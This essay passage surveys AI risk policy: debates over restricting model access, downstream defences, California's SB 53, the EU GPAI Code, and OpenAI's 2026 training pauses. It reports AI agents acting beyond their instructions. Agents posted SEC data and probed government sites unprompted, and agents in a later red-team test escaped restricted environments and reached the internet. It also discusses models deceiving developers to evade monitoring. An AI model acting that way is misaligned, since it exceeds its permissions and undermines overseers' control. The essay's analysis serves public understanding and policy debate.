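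Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader case against restricting access in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open weights. They argue that these policies are hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that the policies make society depend on a few models, so a flaw in one could expose every product built on it, much as computer worms once spread because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only the few permitted companies would have the deep access to their models that safety research needs.

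Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that publishing a powerful model's weights keeps power from concentrating but also makes misuse and misalignment harder to prevent.

The conflict is milder when a dangerous capability can be separated from a model's other capabilities. Very few people need help with making viruses, and a biologist who does can apply for access. Refusing that help to everyone else gives a company hardly any political power. A government could require that restriction and still want several independent developers to have the most capable general systems. Separation is much harder in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same skills that attackers want. It also fails for open-weight models if users can restore the capability that the developer tried to suppress.

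### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse downstream of the model, where attackers have to act. They argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. To defraud a company, a criminal might ask AI to summarise employees' public profiles and write one of them a persuasive email. A marketing department could make the same requests. Filters that catch suspicious emails and browsers that block malicious websites work better, and they work whether or not the criminal used AI. In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on screening and the purchase of materials.

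They think the same defences would help against a misaligned system, but consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. In their view, a company would not trust a system with important decisions until the system had performed well on less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

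The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster progress, doubts that companies are so careful. Its essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it after it returned. The essay argues that the most aggressive users of AI, not the most cautious, set the speed of adoption.

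The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, partly because they give people time to develop something better. It doubts that they would work against a much more capable system. In ordinary computer security, defenders assume that their own tools are not working against them and that attackers have limited resources. A spy agency can't assume either, so it also has to make sure that its employees are not working for the enemy. On this view, developers of very capable AI have to use alignment to make sure that their systems are not working against them.

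This disagreement is mostly about how capable AI will become. Good defences outside the model could contain most misaligned systems if AI stays near human ability, but nobody knows which defences would hold if it becomes far more capable than that.

The case for downstream defences is stronger against fraudulent emails than against biological misuse. A detailed request for help with a dangerous virus reveals more about its purpose than a request for a persuasive email does, so refusing it can do more good. Many of the defences needed against biological misuse also don't exist yet.

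In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run. But open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so they would spend those months strengthening hospitals, schools and power grids. They also admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, because protecting thousands of hospitals and water utilities takes thousands of decisions, many of them by people with no security staff, whereas a government can restrict a few companies with one. Restrictions on access and downstream defences therefore work better together than either alone.

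Some policies make sense whoever is right. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They say that encouraging open-weight releases, by contrast, would help if AI develops as they expect but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

### What the laws cover

Company policies often start from capabilities, such as the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI use for weapons and cyberattacks. Legislators have combined the two accounts more explicitly. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) names "malicious uses and malfunctions" as the sources of concern, and covers both in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The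 harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

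Help with weapons fits the misuse account, and evading control fits mainly the runaway-goal account. Unsupervised crime could fit either, because a criminal might start an agent and leave it to work, or the agent might attack somebody without being told to. The clause on unsupervised crime doesn't apply when a criminal directs every step of a cyberattack, as in several of the most serious cases Anthropic reported, however much damage the attack does.

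The threshold is far below the scale of disaster that usually worries people in this debate. The Texas winter storm of 2021 killed almost five times as many people as it takes to meet it. The definition also leaves out some much larger dangers. It covers only single incidents, so it would not include gradual disempowerment. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which could matter if officials used AI to gain lasting power.

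SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover the theft of model weights, which is mainly a misuse problem, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. By default, the companies must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months. Because they define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the law mostly makes each company's own policy a public commitment.

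Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

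The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety chapter for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The weapons and cyber risks mostly concern misuse, while loss of control is the runaway-goal account. Manipulation could be the work of either a person or an AI system. A provider that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it and repeat the assessment until every risk is acceptable. California mainly requires companies to disclose and follow their own rules, whereas the code specifies which risks its signatories must look for.

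New York has its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Competition and the pauses of 2026

A developer that adopts all these safeguards may still protect very few people. Shah and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch to a less secure model from another company, and one company's careful training doesn't prevent a runaway goal in a competitor's system. Safeguards also cost money, because refusals annoy some customers and tight permissions slow research. If customers and investors reward the companies that skip them, neither set of safeguards will last.

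Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect countries to compete by neglecting safety. They think accidents mostly hurt the careless country, and they compare AI with nuclear power, which never caused an arms race and met strong public opposition in many countries. The comparison works for a faulty system that harms its own users, but less well for AI agents that can reach other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did.

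In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Some had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

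The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown by then. President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. Before resuming, it cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and said it had found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors detecting them.

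The exercise also helped against misuse. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and could have let criminals run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions.

OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company will give up some time after its own agents embarrass it, but it is weak evidence that any company would stop for months while its competitors continued. OpenAI also decided for itself when training was safe enough to resume. It expects to pause again as new problems appear, and each time it will have to weigh the danger against the risk of falling behind. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this competitive pressure, but an American rule would not bind Chinese companies. An agreement between the two countries would have to let each verify the other's compliance.
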